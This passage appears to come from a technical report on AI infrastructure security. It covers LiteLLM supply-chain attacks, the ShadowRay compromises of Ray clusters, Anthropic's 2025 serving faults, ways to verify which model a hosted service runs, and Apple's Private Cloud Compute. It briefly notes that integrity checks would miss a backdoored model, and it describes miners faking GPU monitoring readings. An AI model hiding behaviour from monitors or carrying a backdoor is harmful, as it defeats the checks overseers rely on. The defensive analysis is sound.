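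P = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. But the calculation holds only if the thefts are independent, and in October they were not. LiteLLM required two engineers to approve a release, but the attacker got both engineers' tokens by stealing secrets from automated jobs, so the second approval added little protection. Threshold signing needs keys on separate devices that the build system can't reach.

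The signers also have to compare the release with its source, since three people who sign without looking can approve malware as easily as one. This takes time, and LiteLLM relaxed its device rule because it wanted to release fixes more often. A rule requiring three signatures would face the same pressure. If a company must make an exception, it can set an end date and add a temporary safeguard, such as publishing only during office hours and notifying every maintainer first.

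### Waiting before an update

Users who waited one day before installing new releases would have avoided both the March and October attacks, even if they knew nothing about LiteLLM's pipeline. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", which make an installer ignore versions released within, for example, the last three days. Cornelißen also suggests waiting a few days, and pinning Python packages by hash and Docker images by their exact fingerprint.

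Pinning matters most when machines install software automatically. If the insurer installs the newest version from PyPI once a day at a random time, its chance of installing during the malicious period is about 11% for the March attack (152 of 1,440 minutes) and about 7% for the October one (103 of 1,440). If it installs every hour, it will certainly install the malware both times. New servers in a growing cluster run the same risk unless they require an approved hash.

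As with model files, waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, and some companies noticed because their systems crashed. If every user had waited three days, those crashes would have come three days later. Security companies that examine new packages make detection less dependent on early users. In October, according to Park, researchers at one such company, Upwind, were the first to report the malware.

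A waiting period also delays urgent fixes. Six days before the October attack, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to install a patch immediately. A company that made every update wait would have left its gateway open to the theft it was trying to prevent. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner for known flaws. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. But this exception would also let through a malicious release if an attacker controlled the pipeline when an urgent fix was due.

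Delaying an update has become riskier because attackers can use AI to study a public patch and quickly work out how to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM (2026) gave this reason on 27 October when it announced a private registry that offers early access to fixes for the most severe flaws. Registry users can update before the details become public, but users of the public version can start updating only when attackers can also see the patch.

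The insurer can wait three days before installing ordinary updates and review urgent ones immediately. An engineer can compare the package with its public source code and run it first on an isolated machine that holds no real keys.

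## Ray clusters designed for trusted networks and exposed to the internet

Ray, a popular open-source framework for running AI work on many machines, did not check credentials until late 2025. Anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over the network could run programs on it, without first obtaining credentials as the LiteLLM attackers had to. Ray's developers considered this safe because they expected operators to keep strangers off the network. But many operators put their clusters on the public internet, and criminals have been taking them over since at least September 2023.

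### A system built to run other people's code

Large models need more memory and computing power than one machine has. Ray joins machines into a cluster, in which a head node distributes work to worker nodes. A user submits a Python program as a job, and Ray splits it into tasks, sends them to free machines and collects the results. The same cluster can train a model and serve its answers, and it can add machines when demand rises.

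A job can contain any program, including commands to the operating system. If the insurer from the introduction retrains its fraud model on Ray, the job must read the claims database and save a model file, so the cluster needs passwords for the database and the file storage. Anyone who can submit a job may be able to use those passwords.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox reported several flaws in Ray to its maintainer, Anyscale, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Other researchers found some of the same flaws. Anyscale fixed four of the five but refused to call the fifth, the lack of any login for submitting jobs, a vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database lists this flaw as CVE-2023-48022 and marks it as "disputed" (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, 2023).

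In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray's security boundary has to lie outside the cluster, because Ray exists to run code on request and anyone who can reach its dashboard can already run code, so operators have to block untrusted machines. Anyscale also feared that a login would provide only "the facade of security" and make operators careless about the network, but it promised to add one later as an extra layer.

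Critics replied that most people use software with its default settings. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, found that ready-made deployment templates and even Ray's official guide for Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines) encouraged settings that could expose the dashboard to the internet. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the feature for submitting jobs.

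The "disputed" label means only that the catalogue's maintainers have not taken a side, but many scanners skip disputed entries, so security teams relying on those scanners received no warning. Teams that did hear of the problem had no fixed version to install.

### What attackers did with the machines

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had compromised hundreds of Ray clusters in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The earliest trace of the attacks dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

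Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running programs that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers or gave them remote control. The machines also held database passwords and keys to OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some attackers could have altered models during training or changed the answers that customers received, although Oligo reported no case of this.

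Oligo valued the affected computing power at almost a billion dollars. That would rent about 1,160 machines for a year at the highest price Oligo quoted, $858,480 per machine. The estimate covers the hardware, not the attackers' profit or the victims' loss.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. They used compromised clusters to find new ones. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster, typically taking only about 60% of the processing power so that owners would not notice. One cluster had thousands of machines and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers could reach 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. They also stole database credentials and attacked other websites.

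Taking down the attackers' accounts had little effect. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed their software, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

### Why exposed servers are not victims

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, based on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. They put the earlier number at a few thousand but also called the rise tenfold, which would imply an earlier number of at least 20,000. Censys, which also scans the internet, had found only 315 exposed Ray dashboards two days after Oligo's first report (*March 28, 2024*, 2024). Search methods differ, so dividing one scanner's figure by another's does not give a growth rate.

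Some of the 230,000 were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Others may have had a login in front of Ray. If N servers are reachable, a share g are genuine, a share u of those accept jobs without a login, and attackers have taken over a share a of the unprotected ones, then

compromised servers = N × g × u × a

The result would be 28,750 if all three shares were 50%, and 1,840 if each were 20%. Nobody has published the actual shares for ShadowRay 2.0. The count can also be too low, because one reachable head node can give access to thousands of machines that scanners don't detect.

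Counting infections requires evidence from the infected machines or the attackers' systems. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reported such a count for a different campaign, which mostly hit AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 315 | Ray dashboards that Censys could reach |
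| March 2024 | Hundreds | Ray clusters that Oligo Security found compromised |
| November 2025 | More than 230,000 | Reachable Ray servers in the count by Lumelsky and Elbaz, including honeypots |
| October 2026 | More than 3,400 | Servers infected in the campaign that Markovic described |

Operators can't determine from a port scan alone whether their Ray clusters are exposed. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) introduced a free tool that checks whether an outside server can connect to a cluster's ports. Anyscale warned that an open port might belong to another program or require a login, and that unusual firewall rules could hide an open port.

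### Ray's login and the attacks of 2026

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication. The operator creates a secret token, and the cluster rejects requests that lack it. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), Anyscale called token authentication a missing layer in Ray's security and described it as "opt-out", although operators had to switch it on.

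That choice started a second dispute. On 26 November 2025, the security company VulnCheck registered the insecure default as a new vulnerability. Less than a week later, the entry was withdrawn. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry.

Anyscale has since moved towards the critics' position on defaults. From version 2.59, Ray enables authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, though one way of starting them only logs a warning if no token exists. In November 2026, Ray's documentation for the current release still listed the extension to all clusters as planned for version 2.61. Until then, a company that starts a cluster across several machines has to enable authentication itself. The 2023 vulnerability remains disputed, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023),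 an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, still rated it 9.8 out of 10 after the entry's last update in October 2026.

A separate flaw left Ray open to attack even on private networks. A malicious website or advertisement could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the same computer, so a count of servers exposed to the internet would miss these developers. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

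Cryptocurrency miners were still targeting exposed Ray clusters in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that Elastic Security Labs investigated. The attackers entered through an exposed part of Ray that accepts jobs, then replaced the software that reports how hard the graphics processors (GPUs) are working. Monitoring tools showed 0% use and false temperatures of 36 to 46 °C. An operator who suspects such tampering needs a measurement from outside the machine, such as the power supply's meter.

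Given the attacks, the critics have the better argument about defaults. A login that was on by default would have stopped strangers without a token, even on clusters whose owners had never read the security guide. Anyscale was still right that a login can't replace a firewall, and anyone who steals Ray's shared token can run anything on the cluster.

### How growth breaks the assumption

The insurer could reasonably trust its network when three people used four machines in one office. Now suppose it has 60 clusters, run by several teams in two clouds. If each cluster independently has a 1% chance of a firewall mistake, the chance that at least one is exposed is

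1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

With three clusters it was 3%. Automatic scaling can make mistakes less independent, because every new machine copies the same template. One wrong line in that template can expose all of them within minutes, without anyone making a new decision.

Using two clouds adds risk because each has its own firewall settings, and teams often link the networks so that jobs in one cloud can read data in the other. If an intruder enters the less protected cloud, their traffic to the other cloud then appears to come from a trusted network.

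Sharing machines removes the boundary between teams. Suppose a fraud team and a team that analyses medical reports share a Ray cluster to save money. The scheduler may put both teams' jobs on one machine. A careless developer on the fraud team, or a malicious library in that developer's code, might then read medical data without crossing a firewall.

### One job submission under zero trust

A zero-trust system authenticates and authorises every request, whichever network it comes from. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation determines whether that person is allowed to make it. Ray's shared token is only a weak form of authentication, because it proves that the sender has the cluster's secret but not which employee sent the job.

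Suppose Mara, a data scientist on the fraud team, submits the weekly retraining job under a stricter system:

1. Mara signs in to the insurer's identity service and receives a token for her own account, valid for one hour.
2. Her laptop sends the job and the token over an encrypted connection. The cluster rejects jobs without a valid token, even from inside the office.
3. The cluster checks whether Mara may submit jobs to it. Ray's documentation shows how to do this through Kubernetes, with an account for each user and a role limited to one named cluster. Mara's role covers the fraud cluster but not the medical one.
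4. A separate program, which the insurer has to supply, compares the hashes of the code and the claims batch with the approved ones. It also rejects any request for more than eight GPUs.
5. The job runs under its own account. It can read the approved batch and save one new model file, but it can't open medical reports, contact arbitrary websites or approve its own model for release.

If someone steals Mara's token, they have at most an hour to use it, and the fourth step blocks any code the insurer has not approved. If the approved code contains a malicious library, the fifth step limits what it can steal. These protections also work against an attacker inside the network.

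The third step controls only who may enter a cluster. Once Ray accepts a job, the job's code may be able to interfere with other work there, as the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 did. The insurer therefore also needs tenant isolation, which keeps users of shared infrastructure from reading or disrupting one another's work. It can give each team a separate cluster with its own storage passwords and network rules. For medical data, it can also reserve separate machines, so that a flaw in the operating system doesn't expose one team's data to another. The teams would still need hardware isolation to protect them from whoever operates the machines.

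### What the protection costs

Checking a token once, when Mara submits the job, adds almost no time to hours of training. Checks and encryption inside the cluster can add more delay because the machines constantly exchange data. In a hypothetical ten-hour job, adding 0.1 milliseconds to each of a million messages sent one after another would make the job 100 seconds longer, or about 0.3%. An operator should measure the delay on real work, especially when customers are waiting for an answer.

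Separate clusters can cost far more than the checks. Suppose each of the insurer's two teams sometimes needs eight GPUs, but together they never need more than ten. A shared cluster would need ten GPUs, while two separate clusters would need sixteen in total. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an Nvidia A100, a GPU common in AI work, at $3 to $4 an hour. At $3.50, running the six extra GPUs all year would cost about $184,000. Renting machines only while a job runs lowers the bill but makes the team wait for them to start. For less sensitive work, the insurer may prefer to share machines and accept weaker isolation.

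Managing access also takes time. Every machine in the cluster, every computer that submits jobs and any monitoring tool the operator hasn't exempted must have the same built-in Ray token. According to Ray's documentation, the token never expires and is sent as plain text unless the operator adds encryption. If an employee leaves with a copy, the insurer has to restart the cluster with a new token and distribute it to everyone else. Individual accounts avoid the restart, but someone has to create them, limit their roles and delete them when people leave.

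Changing the default can cause trouble too. Under version 2.61, an older setup without a token will fail to start, and an engineer in a hurry can get it running again by disabling authentication with one setting. Ray will log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it, but in a company with 60 clusters, the warning may go unnoticed. The insurer can run an automated test every day that submits a harmless job without a token to each cluster and shuts off network access to any cluster that accepts it.

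## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults and how users can check which model answers

Adding servers and rebalancing traffic can change what a model writes, even without an intruder or a change to the weights. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some answers from its Claude models worse. Customers used the same model names throughout and could not tell whether a new model, a faulty server or chance had caused the change.

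### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a change that works on one can cause errors on another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traced the complaints to three faults.

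The first fault misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more to the wrong servers.

The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fitted the context, so the answer to an English question could contain a Thai word.

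The third fault affected how Claude picks each token. A large model is spread over many chips, which have to compare results to find the most probable tokens. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to be inaccurate only for improbable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

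| Fault | Start | Models | Share of requests | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Fix began on 4 September and reached Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

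The effect depended on where customers bought access. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults affected neither service.

The share of requests also understates how many people were affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. In practice the chances were not independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got repeated poor answers while their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

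### Why the usual checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group. These checks missed the faults partly because the average effect was small. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the model normally answers 90% correctly, and misrouting halves its accuracy on 0.8% of them. The score falls by about 0.4 percentage points, while chance moves it by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. Detecting a 0.4-point drop at two standard errors would take about 45,000 questions per run.

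Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark may still count the final answer as correct. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The investigation was still widening on 12 September, when Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

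Anthropic fixed the routing, withdrew the faulty changes and added a test for unexpected characters. It replaced the approximate selection method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on live systems. Live testing matters most for misrouting, because every server can pass its own tests and still receive the wrong requests. The repair could change behaviour slightly, and Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to readjust a sampling setting.

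### How the same weights give different answers

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Many models use a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right and rounds after each step, it gets 256. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258.

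A provider that splits a model across more chips, or moves it to a different kind of chip, changes the order of millions of such sums. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists the GPU type, the software version and the way work is divided among chips as causes of small differences, which can grow as they pass through the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

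Errors can also occur when two parts of a system use different numerical precision. In bf16, a 16-bit format, the probabilities 0.4001 and 0.4008 both become roughly 0.4004, so they are tied in one part of the system but distinct in another that uses 32 bits. This kind of mismatch caused the missing tokens that Anthropic had worked around in December 2024.

Serving software also decides what text reaches the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, made in March and April 2026. The first lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later step, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. The third added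 an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, which made Claude's code worse.

The API that other companies use was unaffected, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic had tested the length limits for weeks without seeing a regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ (2026) reports that many employees were also using different builds from the public. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. The postmortem did not confirm every claim in that audit, but the symptoms largely matched. Customers who keep logs can therefore find evidence that the provider's own tests missed.

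### What a model's name leaves open

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Its customers, like those of other providers, have to take that on trust. A provider could save money by answering some requests with a smaller model, or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its weights with fewer bits). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at four. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also lists skipping layers, shortening the context, using a cheaper hidden prompt, reducing reasoning and reusing an old answer to a similar question.

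Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of the security of hosted models, call the missing guarantee service integrity. For every request x in the customer's workload, it requires

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

Here M\*(x) is the distribution of answers from the model the customer contracted for, S(x) is the distribution from the service that responds, and D is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The allowance ε covers harmless differences between machines. The definition also requires that the bill match the tokens the service used. This is hard to check for models that reason before they answer, because the hidden reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the visible text.

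A single answer can't settle whether this condition holds, so customers need many answers, or evidence from inside the provider's system.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of a service's answers with a reference sample. The reference can come from the published weights if the model is open. Customers of a closed model can only use answers they saved earlier, so the test can reveal a change but can't show that the first version was the advertised one.

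The test measures how similar answers are within each sample and between the two samples:

distance = (average match within the old sample) + (average match within the new sample) − 2 × (average match between samples)

For long answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a one-word answer. Suppose the insurer from the introduction asks its rented language model five times each month whether to "pay" or "refer" a borderline claim. In January, the model answers "pay" all five times. In June, it answers "pay" once and "refer" four times.

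All pairs of January answers match, so the first average is 1. Among the June answers, 6 of the 10 pairs match, so the second average is 0.6. Between the two samples, 5 of the 25 pairs match, so the third is 0.2. The distance is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

To find out how often chance would produce such a distance, the insurer pools the ten answers and divides them into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways.

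| "Pay" answers in the two groups | Number of divisions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1, or 1 and 5 | 12 | 1.20 |
| 4 and 2, or 2 and 4 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 3 | 120 | −0.24 |

Only 12 of the 252 divisions, or 4.8%, give a distance at least as large as the real one. At the common 5% limit, the insurer can conclude that the service has probably changed. If one more June answer had been "pay", the share would have been about 17% and the result inconclusive.

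In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that in the median case it detected a real change about three times in four. It detected most swaps between different models every time, but detected swaps between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B only 75% of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

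Other results are less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested quantized versions of smaller models and found power below 20%, usually near 5%. A test that raised random alarms at the 5% limit would do equally well. It also examined providers that substitute another model for only some requests. If a share q of the answers comes from a different model, the distance shrinks to q² of its full value:

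- At 20%, it is 4% of the full value.
- At 0.8%, the initial rate of Anthropic's misrouting, it is 0.0064%.

A user who checked a few hundred answers would almost certainly have missed the misrouting in its early weeks, even if the affected servers had been running an entirely different model.

As with the drift tests on claims, a positive result does not identify the cause. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves that a provider can reproduce any change in a model's answers by adjusting the token probabilities after the model computes them, provided that the original model gives every required token some chance. Suppose a model names each of two repair chains half the time. If the serving software doubles the weight of the first, the model names it two-thirds of the time. Retraining could produce the same preference, and no number of answers would distinguish the two causes.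 The insurer has to retest the assistant's decisions in either case, but only the provider can find out what changed.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A hash of a model's internal numbers can't reliably identify the model, because rounding differences between machines would give the same model different hashes. Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, avoids this problem by using only the largest numbers, which rounding disturbs least. They repeated calculations for 2,000 prompts and compared the exponent of each number, which sets its rough size. The exponents matched exactly for 99.2% of the 64 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

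For every 32 tokens of an answer, the provider records the 128 largest numbers and their positions. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial whose curve passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, so the fingerprint of a 1,000-token answer is about 8 KB. A verifier runs the advertised model over the prompt and the finished answer and checks whether the numbers agree within set limits. The check is much faster than generating the answer because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

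In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, even when the verifier used different GPUs. However, the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, so the method suits someone who rents an open model from an untrusted host. A customer of Claude or GPT would need the provider to give an independent auditor access to both.

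The fingerprint also does not prove that the advertised model generated the answer. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model and then run the advertised one over the text to produce valid numbers, which Song calls "laundering". This costs less than generating the answer with the advertised model, because a model processes finished text faster than it generates text one token at a time.

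### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider ran a calculation correctly without revealing secrets such as the model's weights. zkLLM, published in 2024, can produce such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Song reports a time of 803 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 GPU. At that rate, checking 1,000 claims would take more than nine days of GPU time, even with only one proof per claim.

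Besides being slow, zkLLM and similar systems have a problem with number formats. They prove computations by a version of the model that uses integers or fixed-point numbers, whereas providers serve models in floating-point formats such as bf16. The two versions can choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof for the answer it sent.

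FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, checks the calculation the provider actually ran. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. It then serves customers normally while software records intermediate results. After finishing an answer, the provider commits to this record, and a random draw selects parts of it. The provider then proves that each selected part follows from the committed weights, within the rounding error it declared in advance.

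If a share σ of the calculation is wrong and the draw selects k parts, the chance of missing every wrong part is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 51, this probability is about one in two quadrillion. It has to be that small because a dishonest provider might repeat the draw until it gets a favourable result.

At this default setting, the guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half of the calculation or half of the generated tokens. This is enough to catch a provider that replaces the whole model for a request. One stray Thai word in an answer, as in Anthropic's second fault, falls far below that threshold, so a valid proof would not rule out such a fault. Lowering the threshold to 10% multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

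For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Song needed about 5.5 seconds to generate an answer and 570 seconds to prove it, or 103 times as long. Anyone could then check the 8 MB proof in 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. To keep the computation for proofs close to that for serving, a provider could prove about 1% of its answers, as long as it commits to all of them before learning which ones it must prove. If 0.8% of 10,000 answers come from the wrong model, a 1% audit has about a 55% chance of including at least one of them. Song has also produced proofs for a model with 4 billion parameters, though with far fewer random checks. The computation needed for the largest commercial models has only been estimated.

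*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) gives up more certainty in exchange for speed. The server commits to the value of every neuron, and the client picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the client checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where aⱼ is the neuron's value, aᵢ are the values of the neurons that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights between them, and φ is a fixed function. Checking isolated neurons would not be enough, because differences between models tend to appear only in the later layers. Following a whole path also ties the answer to the customer's actual question.

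This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitute model that behaved very differently, as well as several attempts to forge the values. It offers less protection against a subtly altered model. It also reveals some of the weights' effects to the client, which the provider of a closed model may refuse to do.

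### Identity without safety

| Check | What it requires | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A reference sample and a few hundred new answers | The service's answers resemble the reference |
| TOPLOC | Fingerprints from the provider, and a verifier with the weights and full prompt | The advertised model produces these internal numbers when it reads this text |
| zkLLM | Minutes of proving by the provider | A simplified version of the committed model gives this result |
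| FlashProve-Next | A published commitment and about 100 times the computing work for each proved answer | Most of the calculation and most of the tokens fit the committed configuration |
| Random paths | A commitment to the model and to every neuron's value | The server did not use a substantially different model |

All five checks test only which version of a model is answering, not how it behaves. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update would have passed all of them, and so would a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data. A failed check also does not prove that the service has become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two services' answers and the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks.

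Customers also cannot use most of these tools on their own. Only 7 of the 120 studies reviewed by Zhou and colleagues deal with service integrity, and model equality testing is the only defence of that kind that customers can use without the provider's help. None of the seven groups of standards and laws they examined requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request. Hardware attestation, which Apple uses for its cloud AI, works only if the provider is willing to open its system to inspection.

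On the day the insurer approves the language model, it can save ten answers to each of 25 typical prompts, then repeat the test every week with the same settings. It should open a new connection for each request and spread the requests over the day, because a single conversation may stay on one healthy server. At the 5% limit, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. After each alarm, staff should replay old claims with known outcomes before deciding whether to suspend automatic payments. To catch rare faults, the insurer also needs to check live output. Scanning every letter for characters that don't belong in the customer's language takes very little computation, and it would find the stray Thai word that a weekly sample would probably miss.

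## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its move to Google Cloud

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device checks the server's software before sending data, whereas tests of a hosted model's answers can reveal a change only after customers have sent theirs. PCC launched in 2024 on servers that Apple designed and ran. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where it depends on hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA.

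### The five requirements

A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption because its servers only pass messages on, but a server running a language model must decrypt a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system (PCC), describes how an ordinary cloud service can then leak the decrypted text. A new version of the service may accidentally start logging sensitive data, or an administrator may copy user data while repairing an outage, and customers cannot detect either. Apple therefore set five requirements for PCC.

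- **Stateless computation:** a server may use personal data only to answer the request, and must keep none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself must uphold the privacy promises, without relying on staff to follow rules.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers must have no way around the protections, even in an emergency.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker must not be able to go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system, which is easier to notice.
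- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the same software handles real requests.

PCC's software deletes a request once it has sent the answer. As a further safeguard, the server's data disk is encrypted with random keys created by the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chips. The Secure Enclave creates new keys at every restart and never saves them, so anything left on the disk from before the restart becomes unreadable. The servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and nobody can load extra software while they run. Engineers see only a fixed set of measurements and log entries, which makes an unexpected fault harder to investigate.

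### How a phone decides to send a request

Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a long letter from a hospital.

1. The phone prepares the request but doesn't send it yet. It asks PCC for servers that can run the right model, using a relay that another company operates to hide the phone's internet address. It includes a single-use credential but nothing that identifies the user.
2. PCC's load balancer offers a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
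3. For each server, the phone checks a certificate for the hardware and an attestation of the software.
4. The phone checks that the attested software appears in PCC's public transparency log, and drops any server that fails.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it, then sends it.
6. One server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

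The attestation has to tie the software to an encryption key. As the server starts, its hardware computes a measurement M, a hash of the software. The server also has a public key p for receiving requests, and the Secure Enclave guards the matching private key. In simplified form, the hardware signs both together:

attestation = Sign(s, M ‖ p)

Here s is a signing key held in the hardware, and ‖ joins M and p. If the hardware signed only M, an attacker could copy an honest server's attestation, attach a different public key and read whatever phones encrypted with it. Because the signature also covers the public key p, swapping the key invalidates the signature.

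The credential uses a blind signature, which lets Apple approve a token without seeing it. A toy example uses an RSA key with modulus 33, public exponent 3 and private exponent 7. The phone chooses the token 5 and a random number 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends Apple the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. Apple computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28. The phone divides by 2 and gets 14. Anyone can confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, which is the token, so 14 is a valid signature. Apple saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 and 14 when the phone uses them later.

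These steps stop the load balancer from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers also limits what a compromised server can read. If PCC had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them, one compromised server could decrypt 0.2% of requests. An attacker would need to compromise about 340 servers to have an even chance of being able to decrypt a particular request.

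The protection weakens as a person sends more requests. Someone who sends 500 requests has a 63% chance that the single bad server can read at least one of them. The attacker would not know in advance whose request it was, but the contents could identify the person, since a hospital letter, for example, usually contains the patient's name.

Apple also tries to keep tampered hardware out of PCC. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use.

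### How the log proves that it contains a release

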